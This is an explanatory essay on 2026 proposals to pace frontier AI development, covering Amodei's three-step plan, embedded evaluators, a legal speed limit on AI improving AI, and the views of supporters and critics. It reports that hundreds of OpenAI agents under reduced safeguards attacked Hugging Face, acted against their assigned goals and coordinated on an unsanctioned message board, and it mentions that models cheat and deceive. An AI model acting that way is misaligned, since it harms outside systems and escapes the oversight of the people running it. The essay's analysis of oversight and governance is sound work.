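# Staged plans for international AI governance: independent evaluators, common standards among democracies, and coordination with China

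## The events of 2026 behind the staged plans, and the terms they use

A staged plan for AI governance moves in steps from measures one company can take alone to agreements between rival states. The plan at the centre of the debate in late 2026 was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Dario Amodei published that September. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. His plan would slow development of the most capable AI systems, starting inside individual companies, then extending to agreements among companies in democratic countries, and finally to authoritarian governments, above all China.

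Plans for AI governance are staged because of an incentive problem, which Axios compared to the prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even if every leading company would prefer that all of them slow down a little, a company that slows alone loses ground to the others, and the technology advances almost as fast without it. So each carries on. Countries face the same choice. A staged plan tries to solve this by starting with a step that a company can take alone without losing much ground, and that makes later promises easier to check.

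Anthropic is a party to this dispute. It sells frontier models, competes with most of the companies whose pace it wants to limit, and filed draft paperwork in June 2026 to go public.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them. The boundary moves as models improve, so rules for frontier developers need a defined threshold. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published in The Decoder, summarises the threshold Anthropic proposed in June 2026. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and either has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted these numbers reviewed at least once a year, since the computing power needed to build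 a dangerous model will probably fall.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and FLOP is the usual unit for it. Governments can control compute more easily than ideas because advanced chips are physical goods, and the leading makers of the chips and the machinery to produce them are mostly in the United States and allied countries. Export controls are government limits on selling these chips, and the equipment for making them, to other countries. The American controls on China cover chip sales but not remote use, so a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still rent time on one in a data centre elsewhere. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urged policymakers to close this gap.

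An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer capability at low cost. Both matter to any plan to slow AI development, because a limit on the leading companies gains less time if others can quickly copy what those companies have built. Both were in dispute by the summer of 2026. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog about a July industry letter defending open-weight models, which Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never argued for a ban on such models, and he called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

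Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. If better models speed up research and faster research yields better models, progress could keep accelerating, leaving people less and less time to learn how one model behaves before the next replaces it. Amodei writes that this started to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, in about the summer of 2026, but how much AI progress has accelerated is contested. Pacing, the word he and others prefer to "pause", means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. A large part of that safety work is alignment, the effort to make a model's goals and behavior match what its developers intend.

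### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a research institute that evaluates frontier models, found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). OpenAI said the models were running under reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of the tasks it had assigned them.

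Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei concedes. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same disposition could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a worry rather than a calculation, and the reduced safeguards make it hard to infer from the incident how models on general release would behave. The incident better supports a more modest lesson about how its scale became public. Until METR's review came out in late August, the public account was of one or two agents. It took more than a month and outside investigators for people to learn that there were hundreds.

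Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic, which had published an account of incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A rival developer's admission of the same kind of problem is evidence against blaming the July incident on one firm's carelessness. Still, "across the industry" is a broad claim, and it comes from someone who wants every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

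On 28 July a group of the companies' employees published a request of their own, a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count had reached 1,224 a day later, when Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison gives 1,324 for early August. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz considered xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, the one conspicuous absence.

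The statement's signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They warn that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. They argue that competition discourages each company and each country from slowing on its own, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not yet exist. They therefore want Washington to back international work on such tools, both technical and governance, to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now.

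That restraint probably explains much of the support, since people who disagree about what to do can still agree on wanting the option of a slowdown. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said when signing that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, signed because he thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, complained from outside that the wording understated the danger.

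The letter is good evidence that senior people at rival companies want a way to slow down, and weaker evidence that the workforce does. By one count, which divided signatures by LinkedIn headcounts, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, or about 4% across the three. Anthropic staff made up a little under half of all signatories. The people who signed at launch gave automated research as their concern. They signed before METR had established the scale of the Hugging Face attack, which the letter does not mention.

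Pressure to act sooner grew over the next six weeks. The day after the letter came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety sent the companies a letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They called the agents' behaviour a warning shot and judged that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. Amodei's essay, published later that month, went much further than the statement he had signed in July. It said that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, starting now.

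### Democracies first, rivals later

The order of Amodei's steps predates the proposal to slow down. In October 2024, his *Machines of Loving Grace* recommended an "entente strategy", a term he took from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Its lead in AI would give it military superiority (the stick), and it would offer a share in the benefits of AI (the carrot) to any country that supported it. Amodei likened this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer and giving up the competition.

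Rivals come last in this scheme, as in the 2026 plan. But it includes no slowdown and depends on democracies moving fast. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark objected that the strategy was fundamentally flawed and against the national security interests of the United States, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if each generation of AI can help design the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, whoever leads may pull further ahead and become difficult to catch. He concluded that an authoritarian state must not reach that point first, and that the democracies should therefore sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He called this ban perhaps the most important single measure available. Eight months later, the same premise, that AI is beginning to build AI, was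 used to argue that the democracies should slow down too.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper, *2028*, tried to connect competition with China to AI safety. It describes two possible worlds. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and curbed distillation, and its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, so China has no equivalent of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese developers are only a few months behind. People in this debate call the gap in months the lead. Anthropic put it at "at least several months" in May 2026 and admitted that such estimates are uncertain. Anthropic argues that a close race is bad for safety because companies feel pressed to release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A wide lead, it argues, would relieve that pressure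 and give the United States more influence over safety in China. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts from that position.

The claim about pressure is plausible, but the paper bases it on incentives and gives no example of a lead having this effect. A country or company that is well ahead might just as easily use its advantage to get further ahead. The measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, including any that distil its models. That is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

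A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a more institutional form of the entente. Members of a coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and reject the use of AI for repression, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. Countries less naturally aligned with the founders could join once they were prepared to meet the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. At home, he wanted qualified third parties to test the largest models, with testing mandatory and the government able to block the release of dangerous ones. He said more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but thought it was too early to design them. The Decoder's reviewer saw Cold War logic in the essay's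 vision of like-minded states forming an alliance and walling themselves off from the rest.

Between June and September, Amodei kept the same sequence but changed its purpose. The coalition in the earlier writings exists to win and hold a lead, and rivals join it by accepting its terms. Under the September plan, the leading democracies would restrain their own companies and then attempt to coordinate with governments that have accepted no such terms. These aims conflict, because a rival can catch up while the leader spends time on safety. Amodei argues that the United States can take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead, and much of the dispute over his plan is about whether he is right.

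### The three steps and the positions around them

In the first step, "Embedded Evaluators", each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors continuing access, much like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, "Democratic Coordination", frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. In the third, "Global Coordination", the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible and they can verify compliance. Amodei adds that the steps need not come strictly in this order. He later published a second part, which thezvi examined at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

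Four positions have formed around the plan. Amodei and his supporters, including Altman, hold that companies should begin with what they can do alone and then involve others. Opponents of any slowdown think losing the race is the greater danger. President Trump's version, as relayed in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, is that "whoever wins AI wins". A third group considers voluntary pacing far too weak and wants binding law or a complete stop to frontier development. A fourth argues that China has to take part from the beginning, because Beijing will see a scheme that leaves it until last as another attempt to hold it back. The Chinese newspaper Global Times interpreted Amodei's essay that way.

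## Amodei's three-step plan and the support it won

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and a second part on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The first essay is mostly about who should coordinate with whom. The second, mostly about law, outlines what governments should require of every frontier developer and lists what Anthropic had started doing on its own. Several heads of rival companies backed the first essay within days, though they did not all back the same thing.

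### Why now and not in 2023

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because nobody had a good idea of how to use it. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares trying to learn about alignment from them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models sometimes cheat, deceive and break into systems, so researchers can observe these behaviors and test remedies.

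That argument is about the value of a year of safety research, and a reader could accept it without sharing Amodei's alarm over the Hugging Face attack. His claim that time is short rests more on AI speeding up its own development, and the evidence for this has grown somewhat stronger since September. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff. In November METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI's help, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate covers only one company. Anthropic also withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so readers cannot fully check the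 estimate.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He would spend it on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), longer testing, and what he calls operational excellence, which seems to mean doing the ordinary work of building and guarding a model without lapses. He also wants to give the public more time to decide how society should use the technology.

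How much a year or two would help depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If most of the danger comes from haste and carelessness, more time and better procedures should remove most of it. If nobody yet knows how to control systems much more capable than people, a year of careful work might bring no progress on the main problem. Amodei leans towards the first view. thezvi, who calls it the operational excellence theory of alignment, complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion.

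Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they slowed down by a year or more while Chinese developers kept their present pace, they would lose that lead before they had used the extra time. The plan therefore also needs to slow China, through either an agreement or a shortage of chips, and this requirement shapes much of its structure.

### What each step requires

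The plan starts with embedded evaluators because a company can let them in without anyone else's consent. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says the evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, access badges, company laptops, and permissions mostly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. They would check whether the company trains, deploys and safeguards its models as it claims, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

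Anthropic committed to this step in the essay, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. He considers it the key to verifying any later promise. A company that has agreed to limit its training runs cannot easily prove to a rival that it has done so, because the proof is in records it would never show a competitor. An evaluator who can see those records could vouch that the company kept to the limit. This only works if evaluators actually get that access, and thezvi already thinks the companies have delivered less than the employee-like access they promised.

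Coordination among democracies requires competing AI developers to agree with one another. Holland & Knight, an American law firm that analysed the plan, suggests they might agree on a capability checkpoint. Once a model could, for example, exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to meet specified alignment standards before developing or deploying it further. Developers could also agree to limit the compute they use, the nature and structure of their training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. Under competition law, a court might see such an agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output. In a footnote, Amodei therefore asks for government mediation or antitrust waivers, which are legal exemptions that would let the companies agree on safety limits.

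Amodei expects legislation to be slow, so he wants companies to work out voluntary standards in the meantime. He thinks this will go better once there are permanent evaluators to confirm which companies are following the standards.

Global coordination is up to governments. Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Governments could later agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because checking compliance would be extremely difficult.

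He pairs these talks with pressure. He wants the United States to keep its export controls and act against chip smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. He also wants companies to protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and wants measures to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models without permission. In September he defended this pressure on the grounds that American companies should not slow down while Chinese ones are free to press on, and that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could make both sides readier to negotiate limits. By November he had made it part of the step itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The essay also endorses three bills on export controls, which thezvi lists as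 Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

The plan's timing is hard to reconcile with the danger Amodei describes. He worries about a catastrophic swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months, but expects the bargaining position he wants with China to take years to build. Any protection against the nearer danger would have to come from the evaluators, from coordination among democracies, or from a narrow agreement with Beijing reached well before the lead widens. Amodei allows for a narrow early agreement, since his steps can come out of order and he expects some may prove much harder than others. In the second essay he also applauds the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China, which happened when his own second step had hardly begun.

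### Five principles for a law

In June, Amodei thought it was too early to design measures much stronger than mandatory testing. His November essay includes a design for such measures, which he calls an early outline. He wants the law to require compliance, as it does in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

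The law would rest on five principles. The fullest English summary is in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that describes the whole scheme as a way to regulate Anthropic's competitors. Its summary matches Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) on the main points.

Under the first principle, risk assessment, a developer would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and again before release. It would disclose serious incidents to the public, but could share sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators. Internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running a research model that OpenAI had not released, which a rule limited to products would not have covered.

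The second principle is testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. They would also try to break the developer's protection of its weights and algorithmic secrets. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could stop the company from training it, using it in-house or releasing it. These powers go further than Amodei's June proposal, which was about blocking releases.

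The third principle would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, who could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations. The fourth principle is the speed limit.

The fifth has the same name as the plan, pacing the frontier. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures a developer must have in place to cross each one. It could block the training or deployment of a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei suggests giving this role to CAISI, the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He gives no values for the thresholds. He prefers this method to caps on compute, which had been among the options in September. He says little about the change, but it fits his view in June that the compute needed to build a dangerous model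 will fall, since a fixed cap would then let through a growing number of dangerous models.

Alongside the five principles, Amodei says that federal law should mostly leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts that the first two principles would have much effect. The leading developers already test their models, and he cannot see how to specify a risk report that would be hard to game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy that, in his view, is the one it actually follows. His objection to the current outline is fair, because a testing requirement with no pass mark mostly produces documents, and Amodei leaves the pass marks to an agency.

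Hot Air also carries an objection about who would count as a frontier developer. Amodei insists that the rules are meant for frontier companies and would barely affect smaller ones, yet sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress reportedly defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 FLOP. Today's leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as much, and the California and New York laws set the threshold at 10^26. The compute figure does look low, but the threshold Anthropic published in June also required large AI revenue or research spending, which would exempt a small company however much compute it used. The objection is weaker if the sample legislation keeps that second test.

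### What the speed limit would restrict

The speed limit is the most original of the five principles and the easiest to mistake for a pause. Amodei distinguishes between using AI to help with AI research, which every frontier developer now does, and full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He calls self-improvement of this kind "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). He thinks models cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

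Under the rule, a waiting period begins when a developer finishes training a significantly more capable frontier model. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it considerably. Until it ends, nobody may use the new model to improve future frontier models, probably with narrow exceptions for work on alignment, security and safety. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model before anyone uses it to develop the next one. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

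A pause would stop the training of new models. Under the speed limit, a developer could keep designing and training the next model with its own researchers and older models. It could also sell the new model if the model met the law's other requirements. But its researchers would go without the newest model's extra help during those weeks.

How much the wait would slow a company depends on how quickly it develops new models. Suppose a company trains a significantly better model every six months. With a 90-day wait, it could use its newest model to help build the successor for about half of that time and would have to use the previous model for the other half. If full self-improvement arrived and each model could build the next within days, the same wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. The rule would therefore slow development relatively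 little at present and much more if self-improvement took off, which is presumably why Amodei chose it.

The rule has gaps. It would limit how often a model can contribute to its successor, but not how much each generation improves, so it needs the capability thresholds alongside it. Unless someone defines "significantly more capable", a developer could advance in many small steps that never trigger the wait. The safety exception could also be hard to police, since research into making a model follow instructions more reliably tends to make it more useful. And if a developer releases its new model during the wait, rivals could use it in their own research unless the law binds them too. Embedded evaluators could probably catch some of this, because they could see what the company uses its models for.

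Anthropic is trying out a much weaker version on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to improve later ones. Safety and security work can start as soon as the company has approved the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei concedes that two weeks is far less than he wants the law to require. He calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). On the six-month cycle above, Anthropic could still use the new model for this research more than nine-tenths of the time, so the wait tests the procedure but will barely slow development. Anthropic is separately delaying its next training run by at least six weeks, which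 probably slows the company more.

Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of research product management, told CNBC that the company had asked for "pacing, not pausing", according to Freedom Bunker. thezvi points out that only the first reason depends on other countries, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer would show whether he disagrees with people who want a full stop mainly about whether anyone could enforce one, or about the danger itself.

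### What the endorsers agreed to

Musk replied to the September essay with "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that this supports Amodei's argument without naming any policy. Musk had called for a pause by signing the 2023 letter, at a time when Amodei saw no use for one. But Musk's AI company was absent from the July statement, and his reply did not commit it to anything.

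Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said more and attached conditions. The Indian Express quotes him as backing outside auditors and wanting the industry to build mechanisms that would make pacing "more than just talk". He also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster, with room for both open and closed models, and said that the frontier "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". He added that companies should be able to build their own learning systems on models and weights they control, without depending on any one provider. These wishes are compatible with evaluators inside the largest developers, but less compatible with an agreement among those developers on how fast anyone may advance. If freely downloadable models came close to the frontier, they would also be much harder to pace than closed ones. Microsoft sells AI to the businesses whose independence he was defending,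 and it announced a code of conduct for its own models at the same time.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details still needed work. He pointed to his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would develop ways to assess frontier models and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test them in areas relevant to national security. The proposal is close to Amodei's common standards and mandatory testing, but it includes no limit on speed. On 29 November, the day before Amodei asked for a legal limit on AI that improves AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. Hassabis had not promised otherwise, but this suggests that endorsing the general direction rules out little.

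Only Altman matched a specific commitment. On 12 September he agreed that the frontier needs pacing and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The next day he disagreed with Amodei about what had to come first. He wrote that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Amodei also wanted voluntary standards in the meantime and had asked for waivers only for some forms of coordination. A company can admit evaluators and publish its safety methods without a waiver. An agreement between rivals to hold back capabilities is legally different, and Altman did not say in his statement whether he thought that could also go ahead without waiting.

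In the passages The Indian Express quotes, none of the four replies addresses coordination with China. The legal speed limit had not yet been proposed.

OpenAI clarified its position on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed what people can do. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The test for the first threshold would be whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could move as safety methods improve.

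OpenAI's proposal resembles Amodei's fifth principle, but Amodei wants a government agency to set the thresholds and block models that fail to meet them. OpenAI wants the companies to agree on shared standards, and leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This would be faster, since the companies would not have to wait for Congress, but a company could leave whenever staying became too costly. An agreed ceiling on capability is also closer to the restriction of output that worries Holland & Knight than anything Altman had proposed in September.

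Both sides would need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each next piece of a text, so a model with a score of 8 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, whose 22 November essay OpenAI was building on, admits that scores are hard to compare between companies and that they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' record on this measure, but the scores come from the company's internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

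## The case against slowing down

Most of the opposition to Amodei's plan came from the Trump administration and its allies, the chipmaker Nvidia, and smaller AI companies. Their reasons differed and were not always consistent with one another. Some would hold even if AI were as dangerous as Amodei thinks, while others depend on his being wrong about how fast it is improving.

### A race the United States must not lose

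Trump told reporters that the United States led China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, also manages relations with China on AI. On 8 September, four days before Amodei published, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, and that even the large American defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* took his remarks as a reply to Americans who object to data centres near their homes, but the point applies equally to a slowdown. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

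The strongest argument against slowing down is that a country that builds AI too fast may have accidents and then fix what caused them, but one that falls far behind a hostile power might never catch up. Amodei also fears an authoritarian state developing advanced AI first. He and Bessent both want to keep advanced chips from China, and both reject a pause by one country while the other carries on. They disagree about whether American companies could slow down together and stay ahead, which depends partly on the size of the lead. By 3 October Bessent was still criticising "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

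Trump went further and denied the danger. In a phone call to a conference on 14 September, he called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world, The Straits Times reported. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that whoever wins AI wins. In most technologies, a lead of a few months is a commercial advantage. Such a lead would decide a contest between two great powers only if AI were about to become very powerful very quickly, which is also Amodei's reason for slowing down.

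### The benefits that would come later

Trump believes AI will bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*). He wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" in a post quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*.

The case against slowing down is stronger if, as Amodei believes, AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. A year's delay would then mean another year of deaths that AI would have prevented. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

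The harm from delaying cures depends on what the rules restrict. Doctors and scientists could keep using every model already on sale, and Amodei's speed limit would let a company sell a new model during the waiting period. Capability thresholds could do more harm, because they might hold back the models that would find the cures. Amodei answers that progress would still seem fast and that a year or two of extra safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Both the speed of progress and the reduction in risk are uncertain, and he doesn't give a figure for either.

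### Leaving each company to decide

David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI czar, told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they already had a selfish reason to be careful, since a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face massive liability. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that a company should not release a product it is unsure of. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement asking for the means to bring one about.

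This approach needs no new agency, and it leaves the decision with the people who know most about the model. Trump adds that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over the companies. In June, for example, the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. But The Straits Times points out that the White House had to use export control law because the United States has no safety law written for AI.

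Anthropic has since done part of what Sacks asked by delaying its next training run without waiting for a law. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He had also written in October that holding back Mythos from February to June probably gave up much of a several-month lead, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post. Anthropic's restraint did not visibly slow other developers. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

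Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, said that people who think they can control the speed of development are "just deluding themselves" (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*). He thought that cutting the money going into AI would probably take rules, and he doubted that such rules would do much good.

But restraint may cost less than Amodei suggests. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

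Liability works best for harm that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for, but an attack causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage might meet neither condition. Huang's rule also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents involved were running a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Open models and smaller companies

On 15 September Bessent warned the House Financial Services Committee against letting large AI developers write their own rules. He said this "regulatory capture" would stop innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he wanted more open models instead and considered them key to countering China. Chinese open-weight models were by then nearly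 as powerful as American ones and cost users a fraction as much. If American companies offer no good open models, businesses around the world may build on Chinese ones.

Rules written for frontier developers could make open release harder even without banning it. Because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, a law that required lasting safeguards above a certain capability would probably rule out open release above that level, even if lawmakers didn't intend that. Bessent's position also has a problem. He accuses Chinese developers of stealing from American models through distillation, but they could copy a model even more easily if anyone could download its weights.

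Competitors see self-interest in the plan. The Indian Express reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, described it as a few dominant companies asking to bend competition rules and dictate terms to everyone else. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how the plan could serve Anthropic's interests even if the rules applied equally to all. Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators and then asks governments to require them of its rivals, so that a burden only Anthropic had accepted falls on everyone. The article compares this to the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", an alliance between people who want a rule for moral reasons and people who profit from it, except that here one company fills both roles.

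Trump made the opposite complaint. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules could hardly both ruin the large developers and protect them. Protection seems the more realistic worry, because the richest companies can most easily absorb a fixed cost of compliance. A high threshold would exempt small companies that do not aim to reach the frontier. It would help less with a company trying to catch up, which would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

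Huang said in September that AI developers were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. His company, Nvidia, has an interest too, since it sells the chips the race depends on and had just agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. None of these motives settles whether Amodei is right about the technology.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

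Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

Anthropic's own system card from September 2026, the safety report that accompanies a new model, did not support so strong a claim. It found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. A lasting increase of 50% would not have met that bar, but many readers would take "drastically" to mean at least a doubling. The technology writer Ramez Naam also saw no sign of an intelligence explosion in the published trends.

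The best newer measurement is METR's November estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks and said the company was developing its systems twice as quickly. The estimate does not contradict the system card, because AI was only part of the cause. If AI and the other causes contributed equally to a doubling, each made progress about 1.4 times as fast. The estimate also compares Anthropic's pace with the previous year's, so it cannot show that anything changed in the summer.

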